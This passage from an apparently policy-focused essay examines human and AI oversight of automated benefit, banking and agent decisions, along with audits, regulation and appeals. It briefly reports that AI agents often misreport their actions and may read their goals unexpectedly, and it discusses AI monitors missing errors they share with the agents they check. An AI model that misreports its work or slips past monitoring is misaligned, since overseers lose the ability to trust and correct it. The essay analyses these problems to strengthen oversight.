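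In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. But people can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they no longer use. The failures they have to handle are also likely to be unusual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also noted that if a computer decides faster and from more information than a person can handle, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

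Recent medical evidence suggests that skills can fade within months. A study published in 2025 followed doctors at four Polish clinics that started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share that found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the change to 22.4% after it. The study did not assign doctors at random, so other changes between the two periods may explain part of the drop. A benefits officer who has stopped calculating awards herself could lose skill in the same way.

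AI agents give reviewers more to follow than a single score does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who must track an agent's plans, tools and intermediate results while approving one step after another. Many stop reading closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. Experienced programmers sometimes treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do. A customer who did the same with an agent that pays bills would read "pay the card" and never check whether the agent sent £25 or £380.

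Ben Green, a scholar of public-sector algorithms, applied such findings to government in 2022. He reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight and argued that people cannot perform most of the tasks these policies assign them. He thought the policies do harm by making it easier for agencies to justify using flawed algorithms. He wanted agencies to show before launch that the algorithm was suitable and the proposed review worked, then submit both to public scrutiny.

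### What happened when officials and bank staff reviewed AI

In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment with 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. They made lending or hiring decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or one that its designers had made fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their review did not prevent the discrimination. Some said in interviews that they put their company's interests before fairness. Even with more effort, participants would have had difficulty detecting discrimination from individual cases, because a pattern that is obvious across 1,000 refused loans seldom shows in one.

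Judges in Virginia saw a risk score when sentencing people for certain crimes, but could depart from its recommendation. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites a study which found that judges used this discretion differently by race for defendants with identical scores. The courts did not require judges to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so the pattern emerged only when economists analysed many cases. A human reviewer can therefore add a bias that the score alone would not have produced.

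Officials do not always trust software too much. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants in an experiment published in 2023 and found them no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. The officials may have been wary because the Netherlands had just been through a scandal in which the tax authority, partly relying on an algorithm, wrongly pursued thousands of parents over childcare benefits.

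The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from actual child welfare work in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault gave staff some incorrect risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told staff which scores were wrong, but they had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records, which gave them grounds to doubt a score that did not fit.

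In *Better Together?*, the field experiment with American child protection workers, access to a risk score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries, although the workers did not simply follow the score. This shows that people can make good use of an algorithm's advice. But these workers still made every decision themselves, so the experiment does not show that people would catch the errors of a system that normally decides alone.

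In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments across many subjects, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. An agency therefore can't assume that adding a reviewer to accurate software will make decisions more accurate, although reviewers with independent information can help, as they did in Allegheny.

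### When review adds errors

Suppose a system decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 200 wrong. Reviewers read every file, catch 60% of the errors and wrongly reverse 5% of the correct decisions.

- Errors they miss: 200 × 40% = 80
- Correct decisions they reverse: 9,800 × 5% = 490
- Errors after review: 80 + 490 = 570

The reviewers catch most of the system's errors and still nearly triple the total, because there are 49 times as many correct decisions for them to spoil. If e is the system's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and w the share of correct decisions they wrongly reverse, the error rate after review is:

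e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review reduces errors only if the software's error rate is greater than w / (c + w), where c is the share of the software's errors that reviewers correct and w is the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly change. For these reviewers, with c at 0.60 and w at 0.05, that threshold is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7%. If the software got 1,000 of the 10,000 claims wrong, they would reduce the errors to 850. A team that reduces errors when the software is poor may therefore add errors once the software improves, even if the team's own work doesn't change.

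Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful, which is often wrong. If all 10,000 decisions are to stop a benefit, review prevents 120 people from losing money they are owed but lets 490 keep a benefit they should have lost. Leaving aside staff time, the review is still worthwhile if wrongly stopping a benefit does more than about four times as much harm as wrongly continuing one, which it easily could for a family with no savings. But if reviewers check both refusals and approvals, some of the 490 reversals will take money from people who had correctly received it.

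### Helping each reviewer judge better

People are more likely to agree with an AI decision if they see it before forming their own, as Mitchell and colleagues note. An agency can therefore ask reviewers to record a judgment first. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that forced people to think, including one that asked for a decision before showing the AI's. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people liked them less. They also take a great deal of time. The software saves no work if an officer decides every claim from scratch, so this method suits a random sample of claims, or decisions that could leave someone without income. The British benefits department uses a less demanding version, hiding the risk score from staff who check advance payments.

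Planting errors keeps reviewers alert and shows how many errors they catch. Airport security software inserts fake images of weapons into luggage scans and tells the screener afterwards. In laboratory tests, Wolfe and colleagues found that searchers were better at noticing rare targets after short periods in which targets were common and they got feedback. If a benefits agency plants 100 wrong decisions and reviewers catch 60, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Reviewing the planted files takes about six hours of staff time, at three and a half minutes each. Other staff also have to invent believable errors, and the software must cancel them before they affect anyone. Planted errors can't test whether reviewers catch kinds of error that nobody has thought of. Experts would also still have to re-examine some of the decisions that reviewers reverse, to find out how many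 were correct in the first place.

Explanations help less than many designers expect. Lumbroso summarises an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Later work by some of the same researchers found that showing similar past examples improved decisions, but showing the weight given to each factor did not. People using language models judged better when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. An experiment with 124 Dutch police officers, published in 2023, found that they trusted recommendations that matched their own judgment, and that explanations made no difference.

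In the British example of two wages in one period, a message such as "earnings are 100% above last month" would help little, because it only repeats the software's conclusion. Showing both payslips with their dates would let the officer see that the employer had paid early because of a weekend. The agency has to obtain the payslips, which takes more work than generating a message, but the officer can then check the decision herself.

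Mitchell and colleagues also recommend training staff to recognise fatigue, rotating them between tasks and having them keep up their skills. A benefits officer, for example, might decide claims without software one day a week. If everyone on a team of 20 did this, the team would lose the output of up to four people, a loss that managers may find hard to justify while the software is working well.

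### Choosing who checks which cases

Selective escalation sends people only the cases most likely to be wrong. A randomised trial in Sweden tested this idea in breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software assigned the riskiest scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas. This reduced the number of readings by 44%, and the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary group. The result is strong, but benefits agencies and banks often can't check the software's choices as doctors can. Doctors can eventually learn from biopsies and later cancers whether the software chose well, while an agency may never hear from someone who gave up on a claim.

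A second reviewer helps only if the organisation chooses the right rule for resolving disagreements. The table shows results for the same 10,000 claims with 200 errors, if each reviewer catches 60% of the errors, wrongly reverses 5% of correct decisions and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| Arrangement | File checks | Errors caught | Correct decisions reversed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
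| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| One reviewer for every claim | 10,000 | 120 | 490 | 570 |
| One reviewer for 1,000 suspect claims that contain 140 errors | 1,000 | 84 | 43 | 159 |
| One reviewer for every claim, and a second who must agree to each reversal | 10,610 | 72 | 25 | 153 |
| Two reviewers for every claim, either of whom can reverse it | 20,000 | 168 | 956 | 988 |

Requiring a second person to confirm reversals adds only 610 checks and prevents most of the harm the first reviewer does, but it also loses 48 good corrections. Selective escalation leaves nearly the same total number of errors with a tenth of the work, provided the software can identify suspect claims. If it chose the 1,000 claims at random, only about 20 would contain errors, and review would raise the total number of errors to about 237.

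Reviewers do not make mistakes independently. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about US$8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it sent them almost US$900 million of its own money. All three people who had to approve the transaction did so because they believed that ticking one box in the payment software would keep the loan's principal inside the bank, when they needed to tick three. A fourth approver with the same misunderstanding would not have caught the error, but a program that compared the outgoing total with the interest due would have.

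AI monitors can check far more actions than staff can, at a low cost per check, but they may misinterpret the same things as the AI they monitor. Suppose an agent makes 200 errors in 10,000 payments, and a monitoring model catches 90% of the errors it is able to recognise. If it can recognise all 200, 20 remain uncaught. If half the errors come from a misreading that both models share, it catches only 90 of the other 100, and 110 remain. The monitor would also raise fewer alerts in the second case, which managers could mistake for a sign that the agent made fewer errors.

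Language models often make the same errors. A 2025 comparison of more than 350 models by Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Buying the monitor from another supplier therefore only partly solves the problem. A check that uses different evidence is more likely to expose a misread bill.

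### The Financial Stability Board's advice

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body, proposed 12 sound practices for AI that firms could choose from and adapt. Its consultation report acknowledged that people cannot practically monitor AI agents' decisions in real time as firms use more agents. An agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. The FSB accepted that AI might have to do some of the continuous monitoring, but the firm and its staff would remain accountable.

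According to the draft, oversight is meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The FSB suggested rewarding staff for the quality of their reviews and investigating those who approve everything an agent recommends. It also proposed human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's original task, and either human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value. For firms that use many agents, it suggested adapting personnel controls to treat the agents as "synthetic employees".

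The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval and oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. This strengthens the draft, which had already mentioned approval checkpoints. The FSB also replaced its advice about synthetic employees with a warning that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

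Both changes are sensible. A bank can set a rule that software applies reliably, such as flagging any payment above £500 or to a payee added in the past week, and Singapore's SAFR framework has an outcome that sends such cases to a person. A rule such as "ask if the instruction is unclear" is much weaker because it relies on the agent to ask. In the simulated bank tests, the same model asked in one attempt but not in another.

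The comparison with employees could also have misled managers. A manager can reasonably expect a clerk who has handled 500 invoices well to query a strange one, but an agent's success with 500 ordinary invoices is weaker evidence of how it will handle an unusual one. The agent's supplier may also replace the underlying model without adequate notice, a risk the consultation report describes, and the agent's past record may then no longer apply.

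### Protection or a person to blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's known tendency to stop paying attention to automation. Uber had earlier cut the staff in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

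Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) share part of this concern in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control. But they see this as a reason to design oversight properly. They would judge it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe, and they distinguish three levels of ambition. A person may take over when the system fails, detect and correct its errors, or work with it so that the two together do better than either alone. The pooled experiments suggest that the third level is hard to achieve.

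Gaube and colleagues also distinguish the person who corrects individual outputs from those who examine results over time and can change the system. This answers part of Green's criticism, because people who examine many decisions together could have found the discrimination in the European experiment. If an officer cancels the same kind of false debt 50 times, she has found a faulty rule, but her work protects other people only if somebody changes that rule.

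The argument that review mainly shifts blame is persuasive when an officer has 67 seconds per file, no information beyond what the software provides, and a supervisor who questions every refusal. It is much weaker for the Allegheny staff, who had spoken to callers and could see the records. Green's demand for evidence before launch is therefore reasonable, and an agency could meet it at modest cost by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch and how many correct decisions they reverse. If the results show that review would do more harm than it prevents, the agency should not use it to justify giving the system control.

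## Records, audits and official supervision

An agency that tests its own reviewers also chooses which results to publish. Outsiders can check those results, or a single disputed decision, only if the agency kept a record at the time. This record, called the audit log, should let an auditor reconstruct the input, the version of the rule or model that processed it, the output, any action staff then took, and the result for the person affected.

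### A suspended benefit, entry by entry

Suppose a benefits agency suspends a woman's £310 payment for failing to return a review form by 11 September. She says she returned it in time. The log contains these entries:

| Time | Entry | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September, 16:40 | Form arrives and joins the queue | Input |
| 12 September, 02:00 | Rule version 4.2 reads "form processed: no" | Input and rule version |
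| 12 September, 02:00 | Software proposes suspension | Output |
| 12 September, 10:31:05 | Officer opens the case | Human action |
| 12 September, 10:31:23 | Officer approves the suspension | Human action |
| 15 September | Agency withholds £310 | Result |
| 29 September | Staff process the form, which reports no changes | Later correction |

The auditor runs version 4.2 on the data from 12 September and gets the same suspension, so the program ran as written. But the rule checks whether staff had processed the form, when it should check whether the form had arrived. The officer had 18 seconds, which was hardly enough time to look for a form in a queue. The auditor can then search the log for everyone else whose form arrived on time and whose payment still stopped. This might take minutes, whereas New Zealand's benefits ministry had to go through 51,000 client files one at a time.

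An incomplete log can make the wrong party appear responsible. If the agency stores only current data, the entry reads "form processed: yes" after 29 September. Rerunning the rule then produces no suspension, so the officer appears to have overruled the software. The same happens if the agency has replaced version 4.2 with a corrected version and deleted the old one.

For a risk score, the log must also record the threshold in force that day. An AI agent's actions are harder to reconstruct because a language model may respond differently to the same input, so the log has to include the agent's instructions, every request it made to other software and every reply. The bank's payment system, not the agent, should log payments, because agents often misreport what they have done.

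Agencies also need to protect the log from their own staff. One method gives each entry a short fingerprint, or hash, which software calculates from the entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If a manager later changes a logged time from 10:31:23 to 10:49:23, the entry no longer matches its hash. Recalculating that hash would create a mismatch in the next entry, because each hash includes the previous one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the agency should send the latest one to an outside body every day. Hashes can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it.

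### Four kinds of audit

Auditors can use the log in different ways, and "we had it audited" may mean any of these:

| Audit | What the auditor examines | Example of what it could find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Policies, legal advice, approvals and test reports | The 2014 legal advice against Robodebt's averaging | Procedures that exist only on paper |
| Model | Code, data and performance | Amsterdam's unequal rates of wrong flags | Harm from a program that works as designed |
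| Outcomes | Finished decisions, redone from the evidence | Debts that people did not owe | People who gave up or never applied |
| Whole service | Everything from the first letter to the payment, including queues and telephone lines | New Zealand's unprocessed forms | Rare faults, if the auditor follows few cases |

Document audits are the cheapest kind of audit, but thorough documentation is weak evidence that a system makes good decisions. Amsterdam documented its welfare model unusually well, yet the model still flagged too many people in its pilot.

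An outcome audit measures error most directly. If an expert needs 45 minutes to redo a decision, a sample of 400 takes 300 hours, or about eight weeks of one person's time. If 12 of the 400 are wrong, the error rate is probably between 1.6% and 5.2%. This range is nearly the same whether the agency made 100,000 decisions or 10 million. A national agency can easily spare the staff for such an audit, but a small town may not be able to.

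An outcome audit should compare decisions with the law's purpose as well as its wording, or it will miss faults like New Zealand's winter payment suspensions.

### What public auditors have found

In May 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the government's spending and reports to parliament, published an early audit of such systems, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*. It checked nine systems against basic requirements for governance, data and models, privacy and IT security. Three met all of them. The other six exposed the government to risks including poor control over performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. The office responsible for identity data could not verify for itself whether its software judged passport photographs correctly, because an outside supplier had built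 the software and ran it.

In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), the Australian National Audit Office called the tax office's arrangements for governing AI "partly effective". The tax office had 43 AI models in use in May 2024. The auditors found that 74% of models in use had no completed data ethics assessment, which the tax office's own policy called for. The tax office agreed to all seven recommendations.

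Both audits mainly examined how agencies managed their systems, so they provide good evidence of neglected checks but no estimate of how many people received a wrong decision. A model without an ethics assessment may work well, and any of the three Dutch systems that passed could still make mistakes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation of Australian job-seeker penalties had more direct consequences for the people affected because it compared actual cancellations with the law and found them unlawful.

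### American guidance for banks

Official supervisors regularly inspect banks, but in the United States they loosened their rules on models in 2026. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new guidance called SR 26-2. It replaced both SR 11-7, the main guidance since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering.

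The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theories. A footnote also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

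Suppose a bank scores each transfer for fraud, holds every first payment above US$10,000 to a new payee, and lets an AI agent pay customers' bills. All three can affect whether a customer's rent is paid. The guidance covers the fraud score but not the agent, and probably not the US$10,000 rule.

For the models it covers, SR 26-2 sensibly advises banks to compare outputs with what really happened and to keep monitoring the models after launch. The models should be challenged by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. Internal auditors should generally judge whether this work is rigorous instead of repeating it. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than US$30 billion in assets.

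None of this is compulsory. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that AI agents, though left out of the guidance, are still subject to the general expectations for managing risk at banks. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies said they planned to request public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The request was still only planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists no such request up to 2 December.

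OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 4 November, gives the agency's examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence". The framework applies mainly to the generative systems and agents that SR 26-2 leaves out. Its 16 components include human oversight, testing, audit records and independent challenge.

The framework's best idea is to classify systems by what they can do and what happens if they fail, rather than by how advanced they are. The OCC's example is a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. The April guidance does the opposite by excluding simple rules regardless of their consequences.

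Examiners cannot use the OCC's framework to impose new duties, because it sets no enforceable standards and creates no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank "may" document what its agent is allowed to do and test how to suspend it, but the framework does not require either.

Pape reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and that their umbrella group has also published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers for AI inspections. These could help with small banks, which SR 26-2 mostly leaves to their own judgement.

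### Singapore's final guidelines

Singapore chose broader coverage, with guidelines on AI risk that apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed the guidelines in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. Firms must make clear who is accountable, manage risks from each system's development to its retirement, and adapt their controls to the level of risk. The guidelines take effect on 7 October 2027, and firms can introduce them in phases.

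A firm also stays accountable for AI that a supplier develops or operates for it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on AI agents.

MAS can consider whether a firm follows its guidelines when it assesses the firm's risk, and a poor assessment can bring closer supervision. This gives firms a stronger reason to comply than SR 26-2 does, although MAS guidelines are not law and a firm can't be fined just for breaking them. Singapore's voluntary SAFR framework describes how a runtime check on agents might work in practice.

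### Duties on public bodies

Three sets of rules for government systems differ most in how they treat fixed rules and what they do about failure:

| | Who must act | When | Systems with only fixed rules | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI, public or private | 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Generally excluded | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover; each country decides whether public bodies pay |
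| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Most federal departments | Before launch, for systems since April 2020 | Included | Internal government measures, with no fines |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | By April 2026 | Generally excluded | The agency must stop using the system, unless it grants itself a waiver |

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, and AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in water and electricity supply. It also includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, except when used to detect financial fraud. The requirements for high-risk systems will therefore not apply to many of the scores that lead banks to hold payments.

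Suppliers of high-risk systems must test and document them and make them log events automatically. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override outputs and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That is very short for debts. Robodebt demanded repayment based on income from years earlier, and a person disputing such a debt may find that the agency has already deleted the relevant logs.

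Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A screen with a working override button could meet much of the design requirement even if the officer using it had only 67 seconds per file. The agency has a separate duty to give the officer enough support, and regulators will have to decide how strictly to interpret that duty.

These duties were to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to the dates in the table (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. A faulty benefits model already in use could therefore run for years before the Act's main safeguards apply to it.

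Canada's directive has a broader definition, covering any technology that helps or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision about a person or business, including software that follows fixed rules. It would have covered Robodebt if Canada's federal government had run the scheme. Before launch, a department must answer a published questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system in one of four impact levels. At the two highest, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also monitor results and document decisions. The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave departments a year to make existing systems comply with the changes.

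The main weakness is enforcement, because the government polices itself. The directive also doesn't bind provinces, which run most social assistance.

The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and arrange for human oversight. They must also give people a way to challenge decisions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements after a written assessment, and must report waivers to the budget office.

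Requiring an agency to stop using a non-compliant system is the right penalty when the system takes money away. But the agency that wants the system also decides whether it complies. The memorandum would not have covered Michigan's fraud software, even without the exclusion for fixed rules, because state agencies run unemployment insurance and food benefits.

### Who pays the auditor, and what suppliers withhold

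For most high-risk uses, including decisions about public benefits, the EU AI Act lets the supplier assess its own system before selling it. Hiring an outside auditor is an improvement, but a firm that chooses and pays the auditor can pick a lenient one or limit the audit to questions it expects to pass.

The best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and colleagues. Normally each plant hired its own auditor. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so independent payment alone may not explain the improvement.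 The combination would still suit audits of risk scores, since a second expert can redo some of the same decisions. Public audit offices already avoid part of the problem because the agencies they examine don't hire them.

Even an independent auditor can check only what it has access to. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a supplier may withhold the code, data or method behind a model, but still expects banks to validate it. Banks can do this partly. A bank can run 10,000 past payments through the model and compare its scores with what happened, without seeing its code. But the bank can't tell which past cases the supplier used to train the model, so the test may include some of them. It also can't rerun an earlier decision if the supplier has since replaced that version of the model.

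An auditor who is bound to secrecy should be able to examine a supplier's model, even though suppliers have a legitimate interest in keeping their methods from competitors and publishing a fraud model's details would help fraudsters. Canada's directive requires the government to keep the right to access and test proprietary software for audits, investigations and court cases. A buyer should obtain this right before signing the contract, along with the supplier's promise to keep old versions and give notice of new ones.

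### Whether the rules should bind

Critics of the American approach object that regulators removed an imperfect framework without replacing it for the fastest-changing systems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that bankers must sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general want stronger protections from Congress, while federal agencies have left agents out of their guidance. Voluntary guidance is also weaker when regulators find it harder to criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for such criticism. The OCC completed one such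 rule in August. As proposed in 2025, it focused on practices likely to cause material harm to a bank's finances, but a bank can wrongly freeze thousands of accounts without causing itself such harm.

Others think new rules are unnecessary or premature. Harker, in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), argues that examiners can use existing tools to make sure AI operates safely. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the agencies' decision, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework and that not using models also carries risks. A bank that delays a better fraud model for a year while it completes paperwork will let through fraud that the model would have stopped. Meanwhile, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount,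 Sources Say*, cite six people who describe supervisors' growing efforts to contain AI risks.

A binding rule achieves little if nobody enforces it. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias each year and to publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders couldn't tell, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

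Rules are most likely to age quickly when they single out a technology. SR 26-2's definition of a model does not fit agents, so regulators need a new document to cover them. Canada's directive has covered fixed rules, statistical scores and machine learning under one definition since 2019, because that definition is based on the decision made about a person. A duty to keep the evidence behind every suspended benefit or frozen account would age just as slowly. It would also cost little compared with an outcome audit. Regulators could require outcome audits every year from national agencies and large banks, but less often from a small town.

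## Appeals, correction and who bears the loss

An audit can estimate how many payments an agency gets wrong, but it doesn't repay the woman who lost £310 while her form sat in a queue. She can get her money back by appealing. Her appeal can also help staff find the rule that treated unprocessed forms as missing, and everyone else who lost money because of it.

Correcting an error in one person's case does not automatically correct it for everyone else. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Australian tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that income averaging, the method Robodebt used, could not prove a debt on its own. Centrelink, the benefits agency, accepted each ruling only for the case concerned. It did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which published its rulings, so few people saw Carney's reasoning and Robodebt continued for more than two years.

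In Idaho, disabled people sued together in 2012 after the state cut their Medicaid support budgets. The state had called its budget formula a trade secret, but the lawsuit made it public and revealed that officials had discarded much of their data as faulty before building it. In 2016, in a case covering about 4,000 people, a federal judge held that the formula violated the constitutional right to due process.

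### Why few appeals do not mean few errors

People appeal only if they receive the notice, understand it, think they could win, and have the time and evidence to try. After Britain introduced mandatory reconsideration, social security appeals fell from about 507,000 in 2012–13 to about 112,000 in 2014–15. Fewer medical assessments of sickness claims explain part of the drop, but claimants also won a larger share of the remaining hearings. If appeals had fallen only because officials became more accurate, claimants would probably have won less often.

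The number of appeals can be a poor guide to the number of wrong decisions. In Medicare Advantage, a privately run version of the American public health insurance for older people, insurers often require approval before treatment. They fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals.

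If all the reversals were right, at least 9.6% of refusals were wrong (11.7% were appealed, and 81.7% of those were reversed). If the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong equally often, the figure would be nearly 82%. The true rate is probably between the two, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Estimating it would require checking a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

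### From one wrong payment to a repaired rule

Suppose a man's employer installs a new payroll program, which reports his £900 wage twice. The benefits agency's software cuts his payment by 55p for each extra pound reported, a total of £495, so he receives £105 instead of £600. Five things have to happen to put this fully right.

The notice should give reasons. If it lists both £900 entries with their dates and source, he can see the duplicate at once. A letter that says only "your earnings have changed" would not help him much. The notice should also show the calculation and explain how and by when to appeal, and it should reach him by a route he uses.

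**Payment during the dispute.** In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that states must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their aid. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it did not require a hearing before disability benefits were cut off. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. American households that promptly appeal a cut in food benefits can usually keep the old amount in the meantime, but must repay the difference if they lose.

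Suppose 1,000 people each dispute the loss of £400 a month, each dispute takes three months, and 400 people win. If the agency keeps paying everyone in the meantime, £720,000 goes to the 600 who lose. If it recovers half of that, it loses £360,000. Stopping the payments would withhold £480,000 from the 400 who win, and they would get it back only after three months, by which time they could be behind on rent. For a benefit that people live on, £360,000 seems a reasonable price. Continued payment may attract some weak appeals. The duty to repay discourages these, but it also deters people with good cases. Deciding disputes in one month would cut both the agency's loss and the amount withheld by two thirds.

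From 1 January 2027, California businesses must try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). That helps only if the person who answers can change the result. A call handler who sees the same £1,800 on her screen but can't change it can only repeat what the chatbot told him. He needs someone who can look at his payslip and restore the £495 that day.

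If the officer corrects only this month's award, the duplicate wage stays in the tax records, and another program may later raise a debt from it. To prevent this, the employer has to correct its report. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, and it generally requires an organisation to pass the correction on to others who received the data.

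A payroll program that reported one person's wages twice may have done the same to hundreds of others, and the agency can look for them without waiting for complaints. The law sometimes limits what those people can recover. When a British tribunal rules in a test case that officials have misread benefit law, other claimants generally cannot get arrears for the period before the ruling. This protects public funds from very large bills, but it also means an agency saves more money the longer its mistake goes unchallenged.

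### The European right to a human decision and an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article covers decisions made by fixed rules as well as by AI, so it could apply to software like Robodebt's.

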